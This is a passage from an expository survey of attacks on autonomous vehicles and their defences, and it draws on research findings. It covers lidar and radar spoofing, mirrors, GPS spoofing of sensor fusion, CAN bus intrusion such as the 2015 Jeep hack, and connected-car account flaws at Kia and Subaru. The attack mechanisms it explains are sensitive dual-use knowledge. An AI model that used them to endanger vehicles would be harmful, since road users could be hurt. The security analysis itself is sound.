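*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, published by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in 2025, reports tests on cars moving at up to 60 km/h on a private road. No earlier published test of this kind had used a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h. The roadside device used an infrared camera to find the lidar by its laser light, and a motor to keep the attacking lasers pointed at it. It began attacking when the car was about 110 metres away. The researchers call the system costly.

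A person drove the car with a lidar on its roof, and a pedestrian stood 2 metres outside the lane. The researchers made four runs at each speed. They tested two lidars, the Horizon and the Hesai AT128. The AT128 uses fingerprinting, so they modified the attack to fire far more pulses, but only while the lidar was scanning the target area. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, with the attack at 60 km/h and with no attack.

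| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that randomised timing does not prevent an attacker from hiding a pedestrian from a car travelling at speed. At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 metres to stop, and another 8 if the brakes take half a second to engage. The attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until a car relying on lidar alone could no longer stop in time.

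The AT128 results are weaker. At 20 to 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian as often without the attack as with it, so these results are not evidence that the attack had any effect there. In the last 10 metres the detector performed better under attack, which suggests that chance or a poor match between detector and lidar affected the figures. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's falling success at close range to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses. The modified attack did work in stationary tests, where it removed all the AT128's points from an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, and hid a car 12 metres from an XT32 98% of the time for 15 seconds.

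In runs at 60 km/h, the team also tried to add a false wall to the data from the older VLP-32c, a lidar with a predictable scan. The lidar recorded about 1,000 false points on average when the wall was 20 to 30 metres away. The team measured only the points in these runs, not the car's response. In a separate test, a slower vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, stopped for a false wall.

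The device can track only one lidar at a time, and it needs a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. Robotaxi companies may also have private countermeasures. Hiding attacks leave a cloud of random points that software should be able to recognise as jamming, even if it can't detect what lies behind them. Sato and colleagues recommend that vehicles check for this pattern and slow down when it appears.

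Recovering the hidden scene is harder, because a lidar normally reduces the returning light to one or a few points, and once an attack has randomised those points, they hold almost no information about the original scene. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) proposes using the full waveform instead, which records how the returning light varies over time.

### Mirrors and electrical interference

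A mirror can deceive a lidar without sending any signal of its own. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, placed ordinary flat mirrors costing about 60 US dollars in total near a test vehicle with an Ouster OS1-128 lidar. When a pulse bounces off a mirror, hits another object and returns by the same route, the lidar assumes that it travelled in a straight line. The distance it records is

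$$d_{\text{measured}}=d_{LM}+d_{MS}$$

where $d_{LM}$ is the distance from lidar to mirror and $d_{MS}$ is the distance from mirror to object. If the mirror is 10 metres away and a wall is 6 metres from the mirror, the wall appears 16 metres away in the direction of the mirror.

A false wall made this way stays in one place as the car moves, like a real wall, but the lidar can detect only the part that fits within the mirror's outline. A mirror 60 centimetres wide would show at most about a metre of the wall in this example. If the mirror reflects the car, the phantom approaches at up to twice the car's speed. An attacker can also hide an object by placing a mirror in front of it and tilting the mirror towards the sky. The pulses then never return, and the lidar registers empty space.

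Neither randomised timing nor fingerprinting should stop a mirror attack, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses. Yahia and colleagues tested the mirrors outdoors and on a vehicle running Autoware, where false objects led to emergency braking. They used a simulator to try more traffic situations. A camera might detect the mirror or the hidden object, but the vehicle's response would then depend on how it combines its sensor data.

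*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes another way to bypass the lidar's optical defences. The attack uses electromagnetic interference to disturb the circuits that receive the laser light, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam. These components can pick up interference even after manufacturers have tested them for electromagnetic compatibility.

### False echoes for radar

Most automotive radar sweeps its frequency steadily upwards, then starts again. The difference between the outgoing frequency and the echo's, called the beat frequency, is

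$$f_b=\frac{2dS}{c}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object and $S$ is how fast the frequency rises. Suppose it rises by 20 megahertz every microsecond. An echo from 45 metres away takes 0.3 microseconds to return, which gives a beat frequency of 6 megahertz. A false echo with another 67 nanoseconds of delay raises this to about 7.3 megahertz, so the radar reads 55 metres.

An attacker can produce the same error by shifting the frequency of the reply instead of delaying it. A delayed reply can make an object seem closer than the attacker's device only if the attacker anticipates the radar's next sweep. The radar measures speed from small changes between one sweep and the next, so the attacker must also imitate those changes to create a convincing phantom. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, a shift of about 5 kilohertz adds 10 metres a second to the apparent speed but is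 too small to affect the apparent distance noticeably.

In 2016, Chen Yan, Wenyuan Xu and Jianhao Liu used laboratory radio equipment to interfere with the radar of a stationary Tesla Model S, and the car lost track of the object in front of it. MadRadar, a 2024 attack by researchers at Duke University, estimates a radar's settings while the radar is running, then adds, removes or moves objects in its readings. The team's tests on software-defined radios showed that the attack can work in real time, but did not measure how often it would deceive a production car in traffic.

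Randomly changing the timing or slope of the radar's sweep makes it harder for an attacker to produce a matching false echo, for the same reason that random timing helps lidar. Strong radio noise can still drown out real echoes. The radar may detect the interference, but it can't measure the object while the echoes are drowned out.

### False satellite positions

A satellite receiver also measures the travel time of a signal, but the signal makes a one-way trip. For satellite $i$ the receiver measures

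$$\rho_i=\lVert p-s_i\rVert+cb$$

where $p$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ is the satellite's position and $b$ is the error in the receiver's clock, which the receiver has to work out along with its position.

Delaying one satellite's signal by 67 nanoseconds adds 20 metres to the measured distance, twice the error that the same delay causes in a lidar. If an attacker delays every signal equally, the delay appears as a clock error and the calculated position doesn't change, so the attacker has to delay each satellite's signal by a different amount. Jamming is simpler because it only drowns out the real signals with noise. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no fix, but a spoofed one can report a precise but wrong position.

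The format of civilian GPS signals is public, and a modest transmitter nearby can overpower the faint real signals. The 2022 review *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* calls GPS spoofing more mature than the spoofing of other sensors. Galileo, the European satellite system, adds digital signatures to its navigation messages. These prevent an attacker from forging a message, but not from recording a genuine one and rebroadcasting it with a delay.

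### When sensor fusion follows the false position

An automated vehicle rarely relies on satellites alone. Its inertial unit and the matching of lidar data to a map should expose a false satellite position. The Kalman filter that combines these sources normally gives a single satellite fix little influence. In one dimension, the filter updates its predicted position $x^-$ with a satellite reading $z$ as follows:

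$$\hat{x}=x^-+K(z-x^-),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the expected squared error of the prediction, and $R$ is the expected squared error of the satellite reading. If the prediction is accurate to about 10 centimetres and the reading to about a metre, $K$ is roughly 0.01, so a reading that is wrong by 2 metres moves the estimate by only 2 centimetres. But if poor lidar matching has left the prediction uncertain by half a metre, and the receiver reports an accuracy of 10 centimetres, $K$ rises to 0.96 and the same false reading moves the estimate by 1.9 metres.

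FusionRipper, an attack that Junjie Shen and colleagues published in 2020, exploits these moments. The attacker first sends false satellite signals that introduce a small, steady position error, then waits for the vehicle to drift, a sign that the filter is giving the satellites a lot of weight. The attacker then increases the error. Many filters reject readings that are too far from the current estimate, so once the estimate has followed the false signal, the filter may reject the correct lidar position as an outlier.

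Shen and colleagues tested the effect of false satellite signals on the position-fusion software in Apollo, using six recordings of sensor data from real drives. With the best settings for each recording, at least 97% of attempts pushed the simulated vehicle off the road and at least 91.3% pushed it into the wrong lane. When they chose the settings in advance, the average success rate was still above 80%. These results show that fusion can fail badly, but the tests did not involve transmitting false signals to a moving car. On a road, the attacker would also have to stay near the vehicle and track its true position closely.

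Map matching can also be attacked. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a roadside laser that adds false points to a lidar scan so that software matches the scan to the wrong position. The researchers scored places along a route by how easily false points would disrupt the match, then demonstrated the attack on a robot during a long-distance run. They assumed a fixed route, such as that of an automated bus, and a vehicle that locates itself by lidar alone. The second assumption matters most for a robotaxi. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack produces a wrong position when lidar dominates the fusion of sensor data.

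Earlier attacks often failed in places with many distinctive features, where the real points outweighed the false ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) overcame this by changing the injected pattern over time. They also developed a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of movement with the inertial unit's, and report that it detected the attacks and reduced the resulting position error.

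The inertial unit is a useful independent check because an outside laser or radio signal can't directly alter its measurements. But the unit's drift, half a metre after ten seconds in the earlier example, limits how small an error it can detect. The check would quickly detect a sudden jump of 2 metres, but a false position that drifts by 5 centimetres a second could be mistaken for ordinary sensor error.

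## How a sensor error becomes a crash, or does not

A phantom car or a false position does no harm if it doesn't change how the vehicle drives. Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far on a single sensor or detector, so it is unclear whether the errors would have affected braking or steering. Zhang and colleagues traced how sensor errors affect vehicle control for the attacks in their review, which covers drones and ground robots as well as cars.

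### The error propagation graph

They represent each attack as a graph. Its nodes are the means of attack (such as a laser or a sticker), the errors inside the system (such as a false object) and the physical results (such as braking or a collision). Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold before the error can spread. An arrow can start from several nodes, because errors in the camera and lidar together may have an effect that neither has alone. Each node has ratings that describe the error.

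| Rating | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the attacker controls the error |
| Continuity | Whether the error lasts for one frame, several frames or every frame |
| Intensity | How far the error exceeds ordinary faults |
| Distance | How close the error appears to the vehicle under attack |
| Moving target | Whether the vehicle under attack is moving |
| Changing effect | Whether the error changes over time, as a moving false car does |

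An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames rates at most medium for continuity, so the stop-sign stickers of 2017, which worked in 84.8% of frames, would rate medium. Medium continuity is enough to corrupt a track, but corrupting a prediction requires high continuity. Tracking can provide the missing continuity, because a tracker keeps an object on its list through frames in which the detector misses it. Hard braking or a collision also requires an error close to the vehicle.

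Two experts drew each graph separately, then settled their differences. Fifteen researchers from outside the team each checked the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. On each measure, at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs can show that a route to a crash exists and what it depends on, but not how probable it is.

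### A false car at medium range

In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, a laser adds a false car to the lidar data. If the false detection goes straight to planning, it causes hard braking only if the car seems very close. A real car less than 5 metres away returns a dense cloud of points, which is difficult to fake against a modern lidar and a robust detector.

A moving false car can cause hard braking from much further away. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres a second, and a false car appears 30 metres ahead in the next lane, moving at 8 metres a second. It starts 3.5 metres to the side, and the attacker shifts it 10 centimetres towards the robotaxi's lane in every scan. At ten scans a second, it moves sideways at 1 metre a second. After half a second the tracker has estimated this speed, and prediction puts the false car in the robotaxi's path in another three seconds, when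 the gap will be about 5 metres. The planner may therefore brake hard while the false car is still 26 metres away.

Zhang and colleagues believe that existing equipment can sustain such an attack. The lidar tests in the previous section suggest that sustaining it would be hard on newer models. Even on the older VLP-16, the false shape jumped by about 35 centimetres between scans, more than three times the sideways shift in this example. A tracker averages out some of this noise, but it might estimate the wrong speed or start a new track.

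### Errors in tracking, prediction and planning

Tracking usually protects a vehicle from brief errors, but an attacker can exploit it. In 2020, Yunhan Jia and others described tracker hijacking, which shifts an object's detected box in the same direction for a few frames so that the tracker gives the object a false path. If a parked car's box moves 20 centimetres in each of three frames, at ten frames a second, the car seems to be moving at 2 metres a second. A tracker that accepted this speed could move the car's predicted position another 2 metres over the next second, even after the attack had stopped, if the real car was too far from that position to match the track. Most attacks on tracking assume that the vehicle detects objects by camera alone, so their effect on a vehicle with several kinds of sensor is uncertain.

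A wrong label can also break a track. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and, after half a second, discarded the car's track. The new track was too short for the software to predict where the car was going. The Uber vehicle in Tempe lost its tracking history of Elaine Herzberg in a similar way, with no attacker involved.

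Errors in the vehicle's own position spread further, because the software uses that position to place every other object. In another test on recorded data, an error of less than a metre led the prediction stage to show another car accelerating towards the vehicle.

These demonstrations connected published models for detection, tracking and prediction, but a complete driving system contains other steps that may stop an error. For example, earlier attacks deceived a neural predictor that Baidu's Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo relies mainly on the lanes. It also smooths each object's path and may skip prediction for objects that hardly move. In 2024, Lou and colleagues placed objects around a parked car to make it seem about to move, which caused hard braking in their tests. But Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would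 make no prediction for a parked car.

Duration matters too. Sustaining a false prediction over six frames proved much harder than causing one in a single frame.

Some attacks on planning work without deceiving the sensors. In 2022, Ziwen Wan and others searched for places where a harmless object would make a planner brake or take a detour unnecessarily. In these cases, the planner's rules require too much caution around the object. Perception already detects it correctly, so adding sensors doesn't help. The effect depends on the map, the traffic rules and the planner's settings, so an object that stops one vehicle may not affect another.

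### Attacks that get past sensor fusion

If a laser erases a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect her. Zhang and colleagues consider combining data from different sensors, known as fusion, a major obstacle to attacks on a single sensor. The review covers 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, but researchers had tested only 4 of them against a system that used fusion.

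The protection is weaker when the software relies on one sensor much more than the other. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added errors to the detections fed to EagerMOT, a tracker that combines camera and lidar. Errors of about 100 pixels in the camera's boxes barely affected its performance, but errors of about half a metre in the lidar's boxes made it much worse. In a system like this, hiding a car from the camera achieves little, while false lidar data can override what the camera detects. Lidar can't read road signs or traffic lights, so a map that lists stop signs is a more useful check there.

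In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed objects that a vehicle's camera and lidar would both miss. They altered the objects' shape because it affects both the camera image and the lidar points, while colour affects mainly the image. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted its surface in small steps to make detection less likely, simulating what both sensors would record at each step. They could not calculate the effect of a small change in shape through some parts of the lidar software, so they replaced those parts with smooth approximations. The finished cone looked slightly worn or broken.

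The team tested three types of object, each in 100 recorded scenes, against fusion software from Apollo and Autoware. The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time. In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar on a vehicle missed the 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but the team used a miniature setup to test camera and lidar together. There, both sensors missed the object at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. The attack also assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the fusion software, although objects designed for one system worked on another about 75% of the time.

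The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and others published in 2022, uses false lidar points that agree with the camera image. In a simple camera model, a point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears in the image at

$$u=\frac{fX}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length. Doubling both $X$ and $Z$ doesn't change $u$. A box in the image therefore matches objects at many distances, all within a pyramid of space called a frustum. An attacker can move a real car's lidar points towards or away from the vehicle, and the camera will still seem to confirm them.

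Apparent size limits how far the points can move. Suppose the real car is 30 metres away and the attacker makes a full-sized car appear in front of it. Under the overlap test from the first section, with a threshold of a half, the two boxes still match with the false car as close as about 21 metres, where its box has twice the area of the real car's. A lower threshold would allow a larger shift.

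Khan and colleagues propose deceiving the camera with infrared light and the lidar with false pulses at the same time. They tested the idea without lasers by pasting a pedestrian into a recorded image and adding matching points to the lidar data. The detector reported the false pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. This is weak evidence about systems that combine camera and lidar data, because they used PointPillars, which they describe elsewhere as a lidar detector. The false lidar points alone may have produced the detection. They also show only one scene and list several physical obstacles to the attack, including infrared filters on car cameras and the precise timing that false lidar pulses need.

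Fusion also depends on the sensors' data coming from the same moment. When Zhang and colleagues delayed recorded lidar data by one second, a fused detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. A car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 15 metres during that delay. Software that checks timestamps should catch such a long delay, but it would then have to work without current lidar data.

### Checks across sensors and time

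Many trackers keep a running score of how likely each object is to be real:

$$L=\log\frac{P_T}{P_F}$$

$P_T$ is the probability that the object is real, and $P_F$ is the probability that it is a false alarm. A detection that fits the track raises the score. A missed detection lowers it by adding the negative number $\log(1-P_D)$, where $P_D$ is the sensor's usual chance of detecting such an object.

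If a camera normally detects 90% of cars, each miss lowers the score by 2.3. Suppose each lidar detection of a false car raises it by 3. The score then rises by 0.7 per frame, even though the camera never detects the car. Starting from even odds, it reaches 7 after ten frames, which corresponds to a 99.9% probability that the car is real.

Hallyburton and colleagues developed a monitor that also keeps a separate score for each sensor. After the same ten frames, the lidar's score would be 30 and the camera's would be -23, and the monitor would reject the track because the difference is so large. But the monitor often misses a frustum attack, because the real car keeps the camera's score high. The team's other defence estimates distances from the camera image, tracks camera and lidar objects separately, and then compares the tracks.

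The researchers tested both defences on recorded drives, using 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. They assumed malicious code inside the lidar was changing its data. Such code can set each distance exactly, which gives an attacker much more control than a roadside laser does. The table shows the share of scenes in which the attack created a false danger in at least one frame, with KITTI first and nuScenes second.

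| Change to the lidar data | Lidar only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False car added | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% | 25% / 22% | 3% / 2% |
| Real car moved along the line of sight | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% | 35% / 41% | 0% / 1% |
| Earlier data replayed forwards | 33% / 31% | 44% / 31% | 28% / 17% | 8% / 2% |
| Earlier data replayed in reverse | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% | 17% / 14% | 14% / 2% |

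Comparing separate tracks was the best defence against every attack. The paper claims that it lowers the rate to under 5% for all of them, but two of the paper's KITTI results are 8% and 14%. These represent only three and five scenes, so the true rates could be quite different.

The table also leaves out the danger of hidden objects. When the attack removed a real car from the KITTI lidar data, ordinary fusion missed an average of 0.06 more tracks per frame than without the attack. With either defence, the increase was more than 0.4, almost as high as the 0.49 for lidar alone. Both defences treat a disagreement between sensors as a sign that the object is fake, so they discard the camera's evidence that the car is real. They improve a vehicle's protection against false cars but remove much of fusion's protection against hidden ones.

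Other checks look for changes that real objects couldn't make, such as a car suddenly appearing on an open road or jumping sideways. Many attacks are too imprecise or intermittent to pass these checks. Replayed data is harder to catch because the recorded movement was real. It can still look smooth when played in reverse, and in a simulator, reversed data caused Apollo to crash into a stopped car.

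### False alarms and independent braking

If attacks are rare, nearly all alarms will be false. The lidar check from the previous section might raise a false alarm about every eight minutes. Across a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, that would be about 288,000 false alarms a day. Requiring an alarm to persist for several scans would remove many of them, but a glass wall or wet road that causes a false alarm in one scan will often cause another in the next.

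The harm from a false alarm depends on how the vehicle responds. If the vehicle deletes the suspicious object, it may hit something real. If it brakes hard, the car behind may hit it. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 15 metres a second brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars will collide at a relative speed of 9 metres a second (32 km/h).

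Braking at 2 metres per second squared would give the same driver enough room to stop. But the robotaxi would then need 56 metres, which is too far if a pedestrian really is 45 metres ahead. Slowing gently while the sensors gather more evidence is therefore reasonable for a distant object, but not for a close one.

An independent emergency brake, such as one with its own radar, might stop the vehicle for a cone that the main system's camera and lidar have both missed. Cao and colleagues argue that a crash is still possible, citing a study in which automatic emergency braking in popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time. A system that prevents the other 40% is still worth having. They also note that a car behind could hit the vehicle even if it stops in time.

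The brake must also be independent of the main system in practice, because a single attack or fault could disable both if they share a camera or power supply. Even an independent brake can't undo unnecessary braking. The OpenPilot trials showed that it also may not prevent a crash when the vehicle steers wrongly.

### From published success rates to real vehicles

The high success rates in research papers may not apply to robotaxis. Only 15 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed included real-world tests, and only 7 examined attacks on fusion. Researchers rely heavily on recorded drives, simulators and open-source software, partly because companies don't give them access to commercial fusion systems and partly because the hardware is expensive. Hallyburton and colleagues put the price of common 32-beam lidars at over $30,000 and 64-beam lidars at over $75,000. The sign-recognition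 tests described earlier also show how much results on production cars can differ from those in research papers.

A lack of realistic tests is not evidence that robotaxis are safe. Khan and colleagues found that researchers often recommend sensor fusion as a defence without checking whether it would stop the attack they demonstrated. They also found no studies of attacks that gradually degrade a vehicle's perception. Some attacks do work at realistic speeds. In one test, a laser hid a pedestrian from the lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h, although the test didn't include a camera as a second source.

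Both sides could be right. Suppose an attack fools a detector on 90% of approaches, gets past fusion in half of those cases, and causes a dangerous manoeuvre in a fifth of those. Dangerous manoeuvres would then occur on only 9% of approaches. But if an attacker left an object in the road and ten vehicles passed it, the chance of at least one dangerous manoeuvre would be 61%, assuming independent outcomes. Outcomes are not fully independent for vehicles with the same software, because an attack that fails against one will probably fail against the others, and an attack that works may affect many of them.

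The most useful missing evidence would come from testing complete vehicles on a closed track, with all the usual sensors and safeguards switched on and results counted per drive. These tests would show only what happens when someone attempts an attack, so an estimate of the overall risk would also require data on how often people attempt attacks on public roads.

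## Ways in through vehicle networks, apps and fleet servers

An intruder who can send commands to a car's brakes doesn't need to deceive its sensors. Tracking and sensor fusion may stop a false object from affecting the vehicle's plan, but a forged brake command bypasses both. To send one, the intruder has to get into the network that connects the car's computers.

### The CAN bus

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units, which run parts such as the brakes, power steering and door locks. Many of them exchange messages over a shared pair of wires, the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, which Bosch introduced in the 1980s. A classic CAN message carries up to eight bytes of data and an identifier. The identifier shows what the message is about and how urgent it is, but not which unit sent it. Every unit on the bus receives every message and acts on the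 relevant ones.

Each message also includes a checksum, a number computed from the contents so that the receiver can detect damage from electrical noise. An attacker can compute a valid checksum too, so it doesn't expose forged messages.

In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego sent forged messages over a car's CAN bus. They changed the speedometer display, shut off the engine and interfered with the brakes. Critics objected that anyone with physical access to a car could simply cut a cable. A year later the same groups gained access remotely, through the Bluetooth connection, the cellular unit and the radio's software for reading music files, as Valasek and Miller recount in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015).

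New features such as automatic parking and lane keeping also create openings for intruders, because they require the steering to accept commands from the bus. In an automated vehicle, the steering and brakes must accept a computer's commands at every speed, so an intruder who reached that channel could do more than in an ordinary car.

Many newer cars have a gateway, a computer that sits between separate buses and passes on only approved messages. It might let the radio read the car's speed but block anything the radio sends to the brakes.

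### The Jeep demonstration of 2015

Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee because it had many possible ways in, a simple internal network and several computer-controlled driving functions. Its radio connected to the Sprint mobile network and to both of the car's CAN buses, including the one for the brakes and steering.

The researchers used a vulnerable service on the radio to take control of its main processor over the mobile network. That processor had no direct access to the CAN buses, so they replaced the software on a second chip that did. They could then send forged messages to an unmodified car anywhere in the United States. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, noted that an attacker needed access to Sprint's network and that the car's safety systems would reduce but not remove the danger.

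Ordinary CAN messages let the researchers operate the turn signals and locks and display a false engine speed. Diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for testing, could shut off a fuel injector or disable the brakes. But most control units ignore diagnostic messages when the car is moving faster than 5 to 10 mph.

Steering was harder to control because the real parking module kept sending messages that conflicted with the forged ones. In Valasek and Miller's earlier work on a Toyota Prius, the brakes had responded to whichever message arrived more often, but the Jeep's parking assistance shut down when it received conflicting messages. The researchers therefore used a diagnostic message to stop the real module from transmitting, which limited full control of the steering to low speeds.

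The public learned of the attack from a test drive arranged with the magazine Wired. The researchers cut the Jeep's transmission and later disabled its brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch beside the highway, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

Valasek and Miller had first reported the exposed service to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014. The company released a patch on 16 July 2015, and Wired published its article five days later. On 24 July, Sprint blocked the traffic that the attack relied on, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. After that, an attacker had to be close to an unpatched car. Sprint's block probably protected more cars than the patch in the first few weeks, because it didn't depend on owners installing anything.

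A year later the pair turned the steering wheel sharply while the car was moving, according to Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016). They used the same Jeep without the patch, and the attack would have been extremely difficult in real conditions.

### One account system, many cars

Carmakers run servers that let owners unlock or start their cars from a phone. An intruder who gets into the account system can send valid commands through those servers, and the car has no obvious way to distinguish them from the owner's.

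In June 2024, Sam Curry and four others found a flaw in Kia's website for dealers. Curry explains in *Hacking Kia* that the site let members of the public register and then gave them a dealer's powers, including the power to reassign a car to a new account. An attacker with only a licence plate number could, in about 30 seconds, gain the ability to locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop it remotely and sound the horn. The owner received no notification. The flaw affected most Kias made after 2013, although on many older models it revealed only the location. None of the listed commands controlled the steering or brakes.

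Kia took about nine weeks to report that it had fixed the flaw, and the researchers published their findings on 26 September 2024. According to Curry, Kia confirmed that nobody had used the flaw maliciously.

In November 2024, Curry and Shubham Shah found a similar flaw in Subaru's connected service that gave them access to every vehicle and customer account in the United States, Canada and Japan. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that they could start, stop, lock and unlock cars, and retrieve a year of location history accurate to within 5 metres.

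In 2025, Eaton Zveare described creating a national administrator account on the dealer portal of a carmaker he did not name. The carmaker has more than 1,000 US dealerships, according to Malwarebytes' *Online portal exposed car and personal data* (2025). Zveare tested the flaw on a friend's car and could track it, unlock it and start the engine. He believes the attack would have worked on any model since 2012 with a standard cellular unit, SecurityWeek reports, but he didn't test that many.

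An attacker who exploits a flaw in an account system can reach more cars than any roadside attack could, because one server controls access to all of them. The laser used in the tests at 60 km/h could track only one lidar at a time. With the Kia flaw, a program that took over one car every 30 seconds could have reached 2,880 cars in a day, wherever they were, unless Kia had detected and blocked it.

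A Bluetooth flaw disclosed in 2026 affects at least 2.2 million cars with dealer-fitted alarms. It lets thieves unlock doors and immobilise engines, according to UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers*, but they have to be within radio range. The alarm company released a patch on 20 July 2026.

### Updates, maps and models for driverless fleets

A robotaxi company's servers also distribute driving software, trained models and maps. An over-the-air update can change anything the new software controls, so an intruder who could send an update that the vehicles accept would have far more power than one with a Kia dealer account.

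Hallyburton and colleagues list tampered updates and compromised suppliers as ways to plant malicious code in a camera or lidar. They assumed in their experiments that the code was already in place, so the results are evidence of what the code could do, not of how easily someone could plant it.

Auto.cz's *Jsou robotaxi podvod?* reports that Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that the controls for accelerating, stopping and turning sit in a core layer that nobody can access from outside the vehicle. But Tesla updates its cars over the air, so he probably meant live commands, not new software.

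Waymo faces a related concern because the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds some of its vehicles. Waymo says these cars arrive without connectivity hardware or self-driving sensors, and that it installs its own in Arizona. The Blaze's commentary *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (2026) asks who independently checks the remaining electronics, such as the brake and battery control units, but doesn't report any intrusion.

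A false map could leave out a stop sign or move a lane boundary, although the car's cameras might expose the error. A tampered model would be harder to detect, because it could drive normally until a chosen pattern appeared in front of the camera. A car that loses its connection to the map or update server can usually keep driving with its stored copies, but it may not receive notice of a new road closure.

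### The remote assistance link

Remote assistance staff watch live video from a robotaxi and advise it when it gets stuck. At the February hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that they "do not remotely drive the vehicles" and that the car treats their guidance as one additional input. Tangermann reports in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that staff can choose a lane or suggest a path. If these statements are accurate, an intruder with a Waymo employee's access could give a car bad advice but could not steer it directly.

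Tesla's staff have more control and can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a survey of seven companies. Even at that speed, an intruder who took over this control could still block a junction or hit a pedestrian.

All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. No attacker was involved, but the case shows that an intruder might be able to make a car break the law without controlling it directly. One case doesn't show how often the car's checks fail.

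Delay also limits what remote staff can safely do. Motional reported that data took 300 milliseconds to travel from car to employee and 80 to travel back. A car moving at 15 metres a second would cover 5.7 metres during those delays, not counting the employee's reaction time. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, whose remote staff are allowed to drive cars remotely, did not provide a figure.

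Several companies said that if the link fails or becomes too slow, the car is often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. The car must be able to do this without advice, which may be difficult if it had requested help because it could not find a safe path.

### Messages between vehicles and the roadside

Some vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, often ten times a second, and some roadside units broadcast the timing of traffic lights. These messages can warn a car about something its own sensors can't detect, such as a vehicle braking around a bend.

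The sender uses a secret key to compute a digital signature for each message. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted authority confirms that this key belongs to an approved device. If someone changes any part of the message, the check fails. To protect drivers' privacy, a car uses short-lived certificates without the owner's name, so the receiver learns that an approved device sent the message but not whose car it is in.

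A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a message is true. A car with a spoofed satellite receiver will sign its false position, and someone who takes over a genuine radio unit can sign a warning about an accident that never happened. If the unit holds several valid certificates, it may be able to imitate several cars at once. The authority can revoke the certificates, but only after someone detects the problem, and the revocation then has to reach other vehicles.

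A receiving car can compare a message with its own sensor data. If a message places another car 30 metres ahead on an open road and the lidar detects nothing there, the message is probably false. This check doesn't work for a car around a bend, which is where the message would be most useful. A cautiously designed car might slow down for an unconfirmed warning but never treat an unconfirmed message as permission to proceed. False messages can also distort the timing of traffic signals that use them to allocate green time. If the radio fails, the car has to rely on its own sensors.

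### Defences inside the car and on the server

Signatures can also protect updates. The company signs each update, and the car refuses to install any software without a valid signature. A proper signature check on the Jeep's second chip would probably have stopped Valasek and Miller from replacing the chip's software. Signing would not help if an intruder stole the signing key or slipped malicious code into an update before the company signed it.

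Carmakers can also add an authentication code to CAN messages. The sending unit computes the code from the message, a counter and a secret key. The counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old message. A random guess at a 24-bit code has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right, so an attacker making 100 guesses a second would need almost two days, on average, to get one forged message accepted. But the code takes up some of the message's eight data bytes, and an intruder who controls a unit with the key can produce valid codes.

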